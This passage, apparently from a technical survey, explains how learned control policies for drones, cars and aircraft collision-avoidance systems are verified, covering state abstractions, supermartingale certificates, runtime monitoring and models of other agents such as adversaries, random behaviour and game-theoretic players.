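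The network computes a score sᵢ for each action i and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives action j the probability exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ). Softmax is not linear, so mixed-integer programming cannot handle it directly. The method instead solves two optimisation problems per action to find the lowest and highest value of its score over the region. Applying softmax to the highest score of action j and the lowest scores of the other actions gives an upper bound on the probability of j. The lower bound uses the lowest score of j and the highest scores of the others.

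For example, suppose there are two actions, and the first has a score between 1 and 2 and the second has a score between 0 and 1. The probability of the first is then at least e/(e + e) = 0.5 and at most e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The true range may be narrower, since one action's lowest score and the other's highest may occur in different states. If the range is wider than a chosen threshold, the method samples the policy at 1,000 points in the region to decide where to split the region.

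The regions can also be *octagons*, which limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables as well as each variable. In the pole example, the new angle minus the velocity equals the old angle, which is at most 1. An octagon can include this limit and rule out the impossible state θ = 2, v = 0.

The experiments covered a bouncing ball that a paddle must keep in motion, a car that must not hit the car in front, and a pendulum. The only randomness was in the policy's choices. The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means that the tool replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it, which saves states but loses precision.

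| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | Widest permitted range | Merging | States | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
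| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | No | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

The ball is safe for 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction. For cruise control, a finer abstraction lowered the bound by a factor of 20, to 0.031, which may still be too high. More complicated shapes did not always help. Polyhedra that Bacci and Parker fitted to the cruise-control policy gave worse bounds than octagons, perhaps because the polyhedra grouped large areas that later overlapped with the unsafe states.

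The horizons in the table are typically the longest that the tool could handle within three hours. Most of that time went into building the abstraction.

### Noise with a continuous distribution

Both methods require each action to have finitely many outcomes. For continuous noise, the usual approach divides the state space into fixed regions and computes a range for the probability of landing in each one.

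Suppose the gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy has just moved the drone to a position between 0 and 0.5. The probability that the next gust moves it to between 1 and 2 is 0.023 if it is at 0 and 0.157 if it is at 0.5, so the interval for this transition is 0.023 to 0.157. If the drone is known to be between 0 and 0.1, the interval shrinks to 0.023 to 0.036. Nazeri and colleagues define their intervals this way and estimate them from samples of the noise.

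The model uses the same regions at every step, so it does not grow with the horizon. But state explosion remains a problem. With 20 divisions per variable, a system with four variables has 160,000 regions, and each combination of region and action needs up to 160,000 transition probabilities.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the 160,000 probabilities to 80 when the noise on each variable is independent of the noise on the others. The probability of reaching a region is then the product of one probability per variable, so four lists of 20 probabilities are enough. The intervals also become narrower, because the method divides the permitted statistical error among fewer of them. On systems with up to four variables, the guaranteed probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points, and the abstraction needed up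 to 23 times less memory.

However, the number of regions stays the same. A gust that both pushes a drone sideways and turns it would also violate the independence assumption. Like the earlier work by Nazeri and colleagues, this method uses the abstraction to construct a policy. Verifying a given network would also require bounding its outputs over each region, as MOSAIC does.

### Certificates

A certificate bounds the failure probability through a condition on single steps instead of a calculation over time. It is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to each state. V is at most 1 in all initial states and at least some large number U in all unsafe states. From any safe state, the expected value of V after one step must not be higher than its current value. A random sequence with this last property is a *supermartingale*.

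Such a function proves that the system ever becomes unsafe with probability at most 1/U:

1. Stop the system as soon as V reaches U. This happens at the latest when the system becomes unsafe.
2. The expected value of V starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so it is at most 1 at every time t.
3. Let p be the probability that V has reached U by time t. These runs contribute at least p·U to the expected value, and the others contribute at least 0. So p·U ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ 1/U.
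4. This holds for every t, so it also holds without a time limit.

The result is known as *Ville's inequality*.

Many systems should also reach a goal. For these, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale* in 2023. It requires the expected value of V to fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step before the goal. Since V cannot become negative, either the system eventually reaches the goal or V reaches U. The system therefore reaches the goal without becoming unsafe with probability at least 1 − 1/U.

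The original whole-number corridor is an example if the flight has a 1% chance of ending safely before each step. V is 0 after a safe ending.

| Distance from the centre | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0989 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.1977 |
| 4 (crash) | 43.8 | |

At distance 3, for instance, the expected value is 0.99 × (0.05 × 43.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 3.1977. V falls in expectation everywhere, so the crash probability is at most 1/43.8, or 0.0228, compared with an exact value of 0.0224. Checking the table takes three short calculations, even though the flight has no fixed length.

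Without the safe ending, the drone eventually crashes with probability 1, so no certificate of this kind can give a useful bound. For a limited horizon, one can let the expected value of V rise by at most a small amount c per step. The expected value after k steps is then at most V(x₀) + c·k, where x₀ is the initial state, and the probability of a crash within k steps is at most (V(x₀) + c·k)/U.

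For the original corridor, V can be 0 at distances 0 and 1, 0.0024 at distance 2, 0.052 at distance 3 and 1 at the wall, with c = 0.00024. The drone starts at 0, so its crash probability within k steps is at most 0.00024·k:

| Steps | Bound from the certificate | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

A single function V bounds the failure probability for all horizons, and the bound is close because we chose V to suit this corridor. A badly chosen V gives a valid but much higher bound, or no bound.

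### What the verifier has to check

For a system with continuous states, V is usually a neural network. A *learner* trains it on sample states, and a *verifier* checks whether the conditions hold in every state. If they fail in some states, the verifier returns those states to the learner as counterexamples, and training continues.

The conditions on initial and unsafe states only require bounds on the network's output. The condition on the expected value is harder to check because it involves the policy, the dynamics and the noise. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, divide the state space into small cells and check this condition at the centre of each one. To bound the expected value, they also divide the noise into cells and multiply the probability of each by the highest value of V it can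 lead to.

A safety margin extends the result from the centre to the rest of the cell. It depends on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If a state differs from the centre by at most τ, the policy's action differs by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and V at the next state by at most K·τ, where

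K = L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π)

So the expected value calculated at the centre must be less than the lowest value of V in the cell minus K·τ. A larger K requires smaller cells.

A high required success probability makes K large. V has to rise from 1 at the initial states to U at the unsafe states, so L_V is at least (U − 1) divided by the distance between them. If this distance is 1 and the required success probability is 0.999999, U is 1,000,000 and L_V is at least 999,999.

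### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of V. Over the same distance, the network then has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The condition on the expected value becomes

ln E[exp(W(x'))] ≤ W(x) − ε

where W is the network and x' is the random next state. For the same function W, this is stricter than requiring the expected value of W to fall, because by Jensen's inequality the left side is at least E[W(x')]. The smaller range of values more than makes up for this in practice.

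The new check's main advantage is that it needs a smaller margin for each cell. In the new check, an error of K·τ in the logarithm multiplies V by a factor, whereas the old check subtracts the largest error that could occur anywhere in the state space. In one of the paper's examples, a cell with V of about 148 passes the new check if the expected next value is below 145.5. The old check requires that value to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is never negative. To get the same margin, the old check would need cells more than 60 times smaller in each dimension.

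The second improvement is a better estimate of the Lipschitz constants. A simple method multiplies together the largest amplification in each layer, which can make the estimate too high because the strongest signals in one layer may go to neurons that hardly matter in the next. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by its effect on later layers and use the fact that ReLU is partly linear. For a small example network, this reduces the estimate from 10 to 4.

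The experiments used policy and certificate networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The table shows the highest success probability each version could prove for systems with two state variables, and the average time. Each version had ten attempts of up to 30 minutes each and counted as failing if at least three timed out.

| Benchmark | With neither improvement | With both |
|---|---|---|
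| Linear system | 0.999 in 699 s | 0.999999 in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | None, even at 0.8 | 0.999999 in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 0.8 in 721 s | 0.999999 in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 in 252 s | 0.999999 in 137 s |

For one system with three state variables, the improved method proved a success probability of at least 0.999999 in about eight minutes. For a planar robot, also with three state variables, it could prove only 0.9999. With four state variables, it proved 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

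The learner changes the policy as well as the certificate, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy, not the original. This is useful to an engineer who can deploy the adjusted policy, but it does not show whether the original was safe. A failed search does not prove that either policy is unsafe, because a certificate may exist that the learner did not find.

The method also assumes that the noise is bounded and the policy is Lipschitz continuous. The continuity assumption excludes policies that switch abruptly between a few actions, such as the ones that MOSAIC analyses. The two methods' pendulum results are therefore not directly comparable, although the difference between 7 steps in 50 minutes and an unlimited horizon in about two minutes is large.

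### Higher dimensions

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, move the verifier's check into training. Their systems run in continuous time, so the condition concerns the expected rate of change of V instead of its expected value after a step. For every cell of the state space, they calculate how badly the certificate might violate each condition, and training minimises the sum of these violations. If the sum reaches zero, the certificate is proved correct and needs no separate verification.

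The method's scalability was tested on a simple random process that can be extended to any number of variables. The required success probability was 0.95.

| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The method can also train a policy and its certificate together. For a simplified model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, it found a policy that takes the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight with a proved success probability of at least 0.95. This model has three state variables, and the calculation took almost 23 hours.

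For problems with more variables, Kong and colleagues sample states instead of covering the whole state space with cells. With ten variables and 100,000 samples, the calculation took less than ten seconds after preliminary training. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of states with probability at most 0.0013 under the sampling distribution. Using ten times as many samples reduced this bound to 0.00013.

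This does not prove a bound on the failure probability, because the derivation of 1/U requires the condition to hold in every state the system can visit. If V rises in a thin strip between the start and the goal, every run may have to cross that strip, however small its volume. Kong and colleagues therefore claim the high success probability only if the conditions also hold in the exceptional region.

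Reinforcement learning may already supply good candidates for certificates. Many training methods estimate a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) shows that a suitable reward turns this function into a certificate. If the system receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a goal region that it never leaves, the value rises in expectation as the system approaches the goal, so the gap between the highest possible value and the current one shrinks in expectation. The theory covers continuous states but only properties that hold with probability 1, and the experiments used finite grids on which the value function can be computed exactly. A value function learned by a neural network would be approximate and would still need to be checked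 over all states.

### Boxes or certificates

| Method | Horizon | State variables | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 7 steps | 2 and 4 | An upper bound for each starting box |
| Bacci and Parker, random policies | 6 to 20 steps | 2 to 4 | An upper bound that depends strongly on the shape and size of the regions |
| Nazeri and colleagues, factored abstraction | Unlimited | 2 to 4 | A policy with a lower bound on success, at a chosen confidence |
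| Badings and colleagues | Unlimited | 2 and 3, sometimes 4 | A success probability chosen in advance, up to 0.999999 |
| Kong and colleagues, full proof | Unlimited | Up to 5 | A success probability of 0.95 |

Boxes are the better choice if the policy has a few discrete actions, the horizon is short, and the engineer wants to know which starting states are dangerous. Certificates are more suitable for long runs with a continuous policy. With either method, a failed proof leaves the true failure probability unknown, but simulation can help to interpret the result. If the bound is 0.6 but none of 3,000 simulated runs from the same starting region fails, the abstraction or certificate has probably made the bound too high, although the sample could have missed a few dangerous starting states.

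Neither approach has got far beyond five variables with a complete proof, whereas Aurora's network has 30 inputs.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A certificate also depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from those of the real environment. But its condition applies to single steps, so an operator can test it while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting scheme for this test.

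In their example, a robot moves toward a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The robot slips more often on a slope that the model leaves out. The monitor gives each slip a score of 3/4 and each forward step a score of −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets part or all of it on every step. If it always bets everything, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.75 and a forward step by 0.75.

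As long as the model is right, the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alarm is then at most 1%. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 34 steps.

An alarm is strong evidence that the proof no longer applies, and it can come long before anything fails. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the proof still applies, because the robot may not yet have reached the slope.

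## How should other agents be modelled?

A slope that makes a robot slip is equally steep under every policy. A pedestrian, a pilot or another robot may behave differently because of the policy, which makes other agents harder to model than slopes, gusts or faults. There are four common ways to model them:

| Model of the other agent | What it assumes | What the analysis produces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The agent stays within physical limits, such as a maximum acceleration | A yes or no that holds for all behaviour within the limits |
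| Random behaviour | The agent follows a fixed distribution, usually one estimated from data | A failure probability |
| Known policy | The agent runs a program that the engineer has | An analysis of both policies together, with no uncertainty about the agent |
| Rational player | The agent pursues known goals and is good at it | The outcome when each side plays well |

Another agent is simplest to model when its policy is known. If two delivery robots run copies of the same network, a solver query or Markov chain can include both copies. The verification result holds until someone updates the other robot's software.

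### Why a fixed distribution fits people badly

A distribution P(x' | x, a) can describe how people react to a single action. For example, it can assign a higher probability to a driver braking when the car in front brakes. But people also learn over many encounters what a machine will do, and a distribution estimated from old records leaves this out.

Suppose engineers observe pedestrians near ordinary cars and find that one in 100 steps into the road in front of an approaching car. They then deploy a car that always brakes for pedestrians. Once people notice, perhaps one in 10 will step out. The original figure was accurate for ordinary cars, but the new policy changed how pedestrians behave. Another learning program can adapt to the policy in the same way, and it may find weaknesses that no person would look for.

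### Why a full adversary asks too much

The cautious alternative is to assume that the other agent may do anything it physically can. In the original corridor, an opponent with complete control of the gusts will crash the drone in three steps, whatever policy the drone follows.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that no manoeuvre can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. They therefore limit the other aircraft's vertical acceleration to a constant c and assume that the evading aircraft can accelerate by at least c + g/4, where g is gravitational acceleration. If the evading aircraft can reach g/2, the proof covers other aircraft that accelerate by up to g/4.

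Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that other pilots don't normally try to cause a collision. They model the other pilot as an adversary because a confused pilot may do the wrong thing without meaning to. This is a good reason to consider bad moves, but a confused pilot is unlikely to make the worst possible move every second.

### Leaving only the agent's choices open

A compromise is to keep the probabilities for noise and faults and treat only the other agent's decisions as nondeterministic. With the policy fixed, the model is still an MDP, but the other agent now makes the choices.

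In the corridor, let a gust come with probability 0.1 at each step and let a rival choose its direction. The earlier PRISM file then becomes:

```
mdp
formula p = x>0 ? x-1 : (x<0 ? x+1 : 0);
module corridor
  x : [-4..4] init 0;
  [push_left]  x>-4 & x<4 -> 0.9:(x'=p) + 0.1:(x'=p-2);
  [push_right] x>-4 & x<4 -> 0.9:(x'=p) + 0.1:(x'=p+2);
  [end]        x=-4 | x=4 -> 1:(x'=x);
endmodule
label "crash" = x=-4 | x=4;
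```

The formula p is the drone's policy, and the two push actions are the rival's. The query Pmax=? [F<=3 "crash"] returns the highest probability of a crash within three steps. The model checker computes it with the earlier recursion, taking the larger of the sums for the rival's two actions in each round. The result is 0.001, as in the stochastic SMT example, because the rival maximises the crash probability by always pushing the drone away from the centre.

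| Steps | Chance decides everything | Rival chooses the direction | Full adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 1 |

If the crash probability must not exceed 0.01, the policy passes for flights of up to 44 steps in random wind, 12 steps against the rival and 2 steps against the full adversary.

The maximum covers every way of choosing the direction, including strategies that depend on the whole flight so far or that the rival learned by watching the policy. It therefore accounts for people who react, but only through the choices that the model leaves open. If the rival can also make gusts more frequent, 0.001 is no longer an upper bound. The engineer therefore needs a reason to believe that the random part of the model does not depend on the other agent. Such independence is plausible for a sensor's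 electrical noise but doubtful for the number of pedestrians at a crossing.

The bound can still be too high. The rival in an MDP sees the complete state, including things a real agent could not observe. If there are several other agents, the maximum is computed as if they coordinated perfectly, so three unconnected drivers at a junction are modelled as one opponent controlling all three cars.

Computing the lowest probability (Pmin) instead of the highest (Pmax) gives 0 for the corridor at every horizon, because a helpful partner would push the drone back toward the centre whenever it was at 2 or −2. Most people's behaviour lies somewhere between the two extremes.

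### Games

In a *stochastic game*, two or more players make choices, and some outcomes are random. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) describes an MDP as a game in which one player's strategy is fixed. Fixing both players' strategies leaves a Markov chain. An MDP is therefore enough to verify a finished policy against an opponent. A game is useful when the engineer also wants to know whether a different policy would do better.

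PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can treat the drone and its rival as players in a game and compute the lowest crash probability that the drone can guarantee against every strategy of the rival. Over three steps this probability is 0.001, the same as for the existing policy, because moving toward the centre is the drone's best move at every position. More training could not reduce the risk, so the engineer would need stronger motors or a wider corridor.

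It can also matter whether agents move simultaneously or in turn. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and each pilot must simultaneously choose to climb or descend. They collide if both make the same choice. If the other pilot wants a collision and knows the policy, every deterministic policy leads to a certain collision, whereas choosing by coin toss reduces the probability of a collision to 0.5. PRISM-games supports both simultaneous and turn-based games.

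Both pilots want to avoid a collision, so it may be better to model the other pilot as a rational player with this goal. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. One aircraft climbing while the other descends is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse, and so is each pilot tossing a coin, which ends in a collision half the time. Assuming that both pilots are rational and want to avoid a collision does not determine which of these will happen. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after a collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions, and both aircraft descended.

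### A guarantee against anyone and a good average

Sometimes an engineer wants both a worst-case guarantee and good performance in normal conditions. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) call this problem *beyond worst-case synthesis* in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*. They look for a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against every opponent and achieves a required average against one likely opponent, which they model as random.

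Their example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. The car is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but takes more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The better plan is to try the train and, if it is delayed three times in a row, to go home and cycle. This plan takes 37.45 minutes on average and never more than 58.

The commuter has to remember the number of delays, so a memoryless policy could follow this plan only if the state included that number. The algorithm for such problems does something similar:

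1. It adds the time already spent to each state, up to the limit.
2. It removes every choice after which an opponent could force the commuter to be late.
3. It finds the best average among the remaining choices, using the probabilities.

The first step makes the model grow with the time limit, and Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. For long-run averages, the method instead works in phases. In suitable parts of the model, the strategy aims for the best average for a fixed number of steps, then plays to secure the guarantee for a while if its result so far is too low. With long enough phases, the average comes as close as desired to the best average possible without the guarantee.

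The model of the opponent's likely behaviour may assign probability zero to some moves that the worst-case part must still cover. This is useful because a model built from normal traffic will not include everything a reckless driver can do.

A trained policy's strategy is already fixed, so only two checks are needed. A solver checks the safety limit against all permitted behaviour of the other agent, and a probabilistic model checker computes average performance against a distribution of its likely behaviour. An error in that distribution would affect only the performance estimate. In the original corridor, however, every policy fails the first check on flights of three or more steps, so this approach needs a setting where some guarantee is possible.

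### Pilots and intruders

Several groups have analysed aircraft collision avoidance with different assumptions about the people involved. ACAS X, which the FAA developed as the successor to TCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the *intruder*, is on a collision course. It is meant to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its advice comes mainly from a large table that its designers computed from an MDP. The closed loop contains two other agents, the pilot who receives the advice and the intruder.

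Akintunde and colleagues applied their solver to VerticalCAS, a related system made of nine small neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Their model contains no probabilities. The intruder flies level on a constant course, and the pilot obeys each advisory at once but may choose among three accelerations, for example g/4, 7g/24 and g/3.

In the test, the intruder is about 130 feet below and 25 seconds away, and the aircraft is descending toward the intruder's height. The property requires a height difference of more than 100 feet after exactly k seconds. Three choices per second give 3ᵏ sequences, and the tool's fastest mode creates a separate optimisation problem for each, from 3 problems at k = 1 to 729 at k = 6.

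| Initial descent (feet per second) | Seconds at which the property can fail | Time for k = 1 | Time for k = 5 | Time for k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | None | 0.6 s | 146 s | 797 s |
| 22.5 | 3 | 0.6 s | 156 s | 545 s |
| 25.5 | 2 to 4 | 0.6 s | 160 s | 574 s |
| 28.5 | 2 to 5 | 0.7 s | 4 s | 569 s |

Akintunde and colleagues report that the slowest descent is safe throughout and that the fastest spends four steps in the unsafe zone. The exact seconds in the table follow from their equations of motion if the advice is always to climb and the pilot always chooses the weakest acceleration. At k = 5, checking the fastest descent took only 4 seconds because the tool could stop at the first violation, whereas proving safety meant covering all 243 sequences.

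All four cases pass at k = 6, so a check at that point alone would have missed every violation. But none of the violations is a near collision, because the aircraft are still at least 20 seconds apart horizontally. To follow the encounter for all 25 seconds, the method would have to solve 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, optimisation problems. A version that put all the choices into a single problem exceeded its two-hour limit in all four cases at k = 6.

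von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, treat both people as random. They analysed an early version of ACAS X over the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. After a first advisory, the pilot starts to follow it with probability 1/6 at each one-second update and flies at random until then. For a stronger advisory, the probability is 1/5. The intruder's climb rate follows a random walk, changing each second by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second.

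The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state was 0.000692. When the pilot always reacts immediately, it was 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in this model therefore comes from pilots who react slowly. In the most likely near collision with a pilot who reacts immediately, the intruder first climbs faster, then slows its climb just as ACAS X tells the pilot to descend.

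A random intruder would rarely do this, but the system may also depend on the intruder's randomness. When both aircraft are at the same height, ACAS X waits a long time before giving advice, because in the model the intruder will probably drift up or down. Waiting would be more dangerous if the intruder held its height or followed the pilot's movements. The analysis cannot reveal this, since it uses nearly the same model of the intruder as the designers. Cleaveland and colleagues call the random-walk assumption implausible, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou themselves planned to add an adversarial intruder.

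A year later, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues published the worst-case counterpart, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Their model lets the pilot respond in any way that complies with the advice. A pilot told to climb, for instance, must accelerate upward by at least g/4 until reaching the advised rate, and may exceed that rate. One version also lets the pilot fly freely, within limits, before responding. The intruder flies in a straight line with a constant climb rate.

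For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived a region of positions and speeds and proved with a theorem prover that no near collision can follow if the aircraft start in that region and the pilot complies. The proof covers continuous time and has no time horizon. They then compared the regions with 4,461,600 head-on situations in a later ACAS X table, assuming that the pilot responds immediately. In 44,306 of these situations, about 1%, the positions and speeds were outside the region for the advisory that the table gave. No advisory could have prevented a near collision in 11,524 of those cases, and a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

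In one case, an aircraft is climbing and would pass safely above a descending intruder, but ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off, the aircraft meets the intruder 20 seconds later unless ACAS X changes its advice in time.

ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, also asked whether later advice could still prevent the near collision. They checked all 648 billion states in the table. The result depended heavily on their assumptions about the pilot. If the pilot took five seconds to respond and hardly accelerated in the meantime, they found 32 million states where later advice might come too late although a different first advisory would have been safe. If the pilot could accelerate by up to g/2 during the delay and also overdo the response, they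 found 899 million such states. They concede that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

These are counts of table entries, not probabilities, so they cannot be compared with the 0.000692. Some of the states may never occur in flight.

| Study | Pilot | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | Obeys at once, with one of three accelerations | Level and straight |
| von Essen and Giannakopoulou | Random delay | Random changes in climb rate |
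| Jeannin and colleagues | Any response that complies, after a limited delay | Straight, at a constant climb rate |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Follows the best strategy | Adversary with limited acceleration or closing speed |

Cleaveland and colleagues give the intruder more freedom than the other studies do, but they also assume a better pilot. They prove that safe advice always leaves the pilot some way to avoid a near collision, such as accelerating harder than the advisory requires. This does not show that a real pilot, or a trained policy, will take it. Jeannin and colleagues prove that every compliant response is safe, which is a stronger guarantee, but their intruder has less freedom.

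The assumptions about pilot delay also differ more than they appear to. ACAS X's designers expect pilots to respond to a first advisory within five seconds, and Jeannin and colleagues treat such a limit as firm. In the random model, five seconds is only the average delay, and the pilot takes longer in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of cases. A worst-case proof for delays of up to five seconds would therefore not cover about a third of those encounters.

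A mixed model could keep the random delay but allow the intruder any manoeuvre within a realistic limit on acceleration. Delays are fairly easy to measure in flight simulators, but a distribution for intruders' behaviour is much harder to find for conflicts that a new system handles differently from the old one.

### Several learned policies at once

If all the agents are learned policies, the engineer may be able to include them all in the model, as with the two delivery robots, but the model can become very large. Ten drones with nine possible positions each have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint positions. Marzari and colleagues list verifying multi-agent systems among the field's open challenges.

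For cooperative teams, Marzari and colleagues propose a definition of safety that lets an engineer verify the agents separately and in parallel. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and the team fails if any agent can reach a situation in which it chooses an unsafe action, so the least safe agent determines the result. The researchers leave open when such checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

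Checking each agent's policy separately is not enough if each check assumes that the other agents behave simply. Suppose two aircraft follow the same policy of descending whenever another aircraft approaches at the same height. Each is safe against an intruder that flies straight on, but when they meet each other, both descend and they collide. Separate checks are enough if each proof covers everything the other agents' policies might do. For two aircraft, one such proof suffices, because any collision would involve the aircraft it covers.

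That requirement brings back the conservatism of a full adversary, although the other agents' policies can reduce it. For example, if the engineer can prove that no drone in a fleet ever exceeds a certain speed, the proof for each drone only has to consider neighbours that stay within this limit. For opponents from outside the fleet, the engineer can assume only physical limits.
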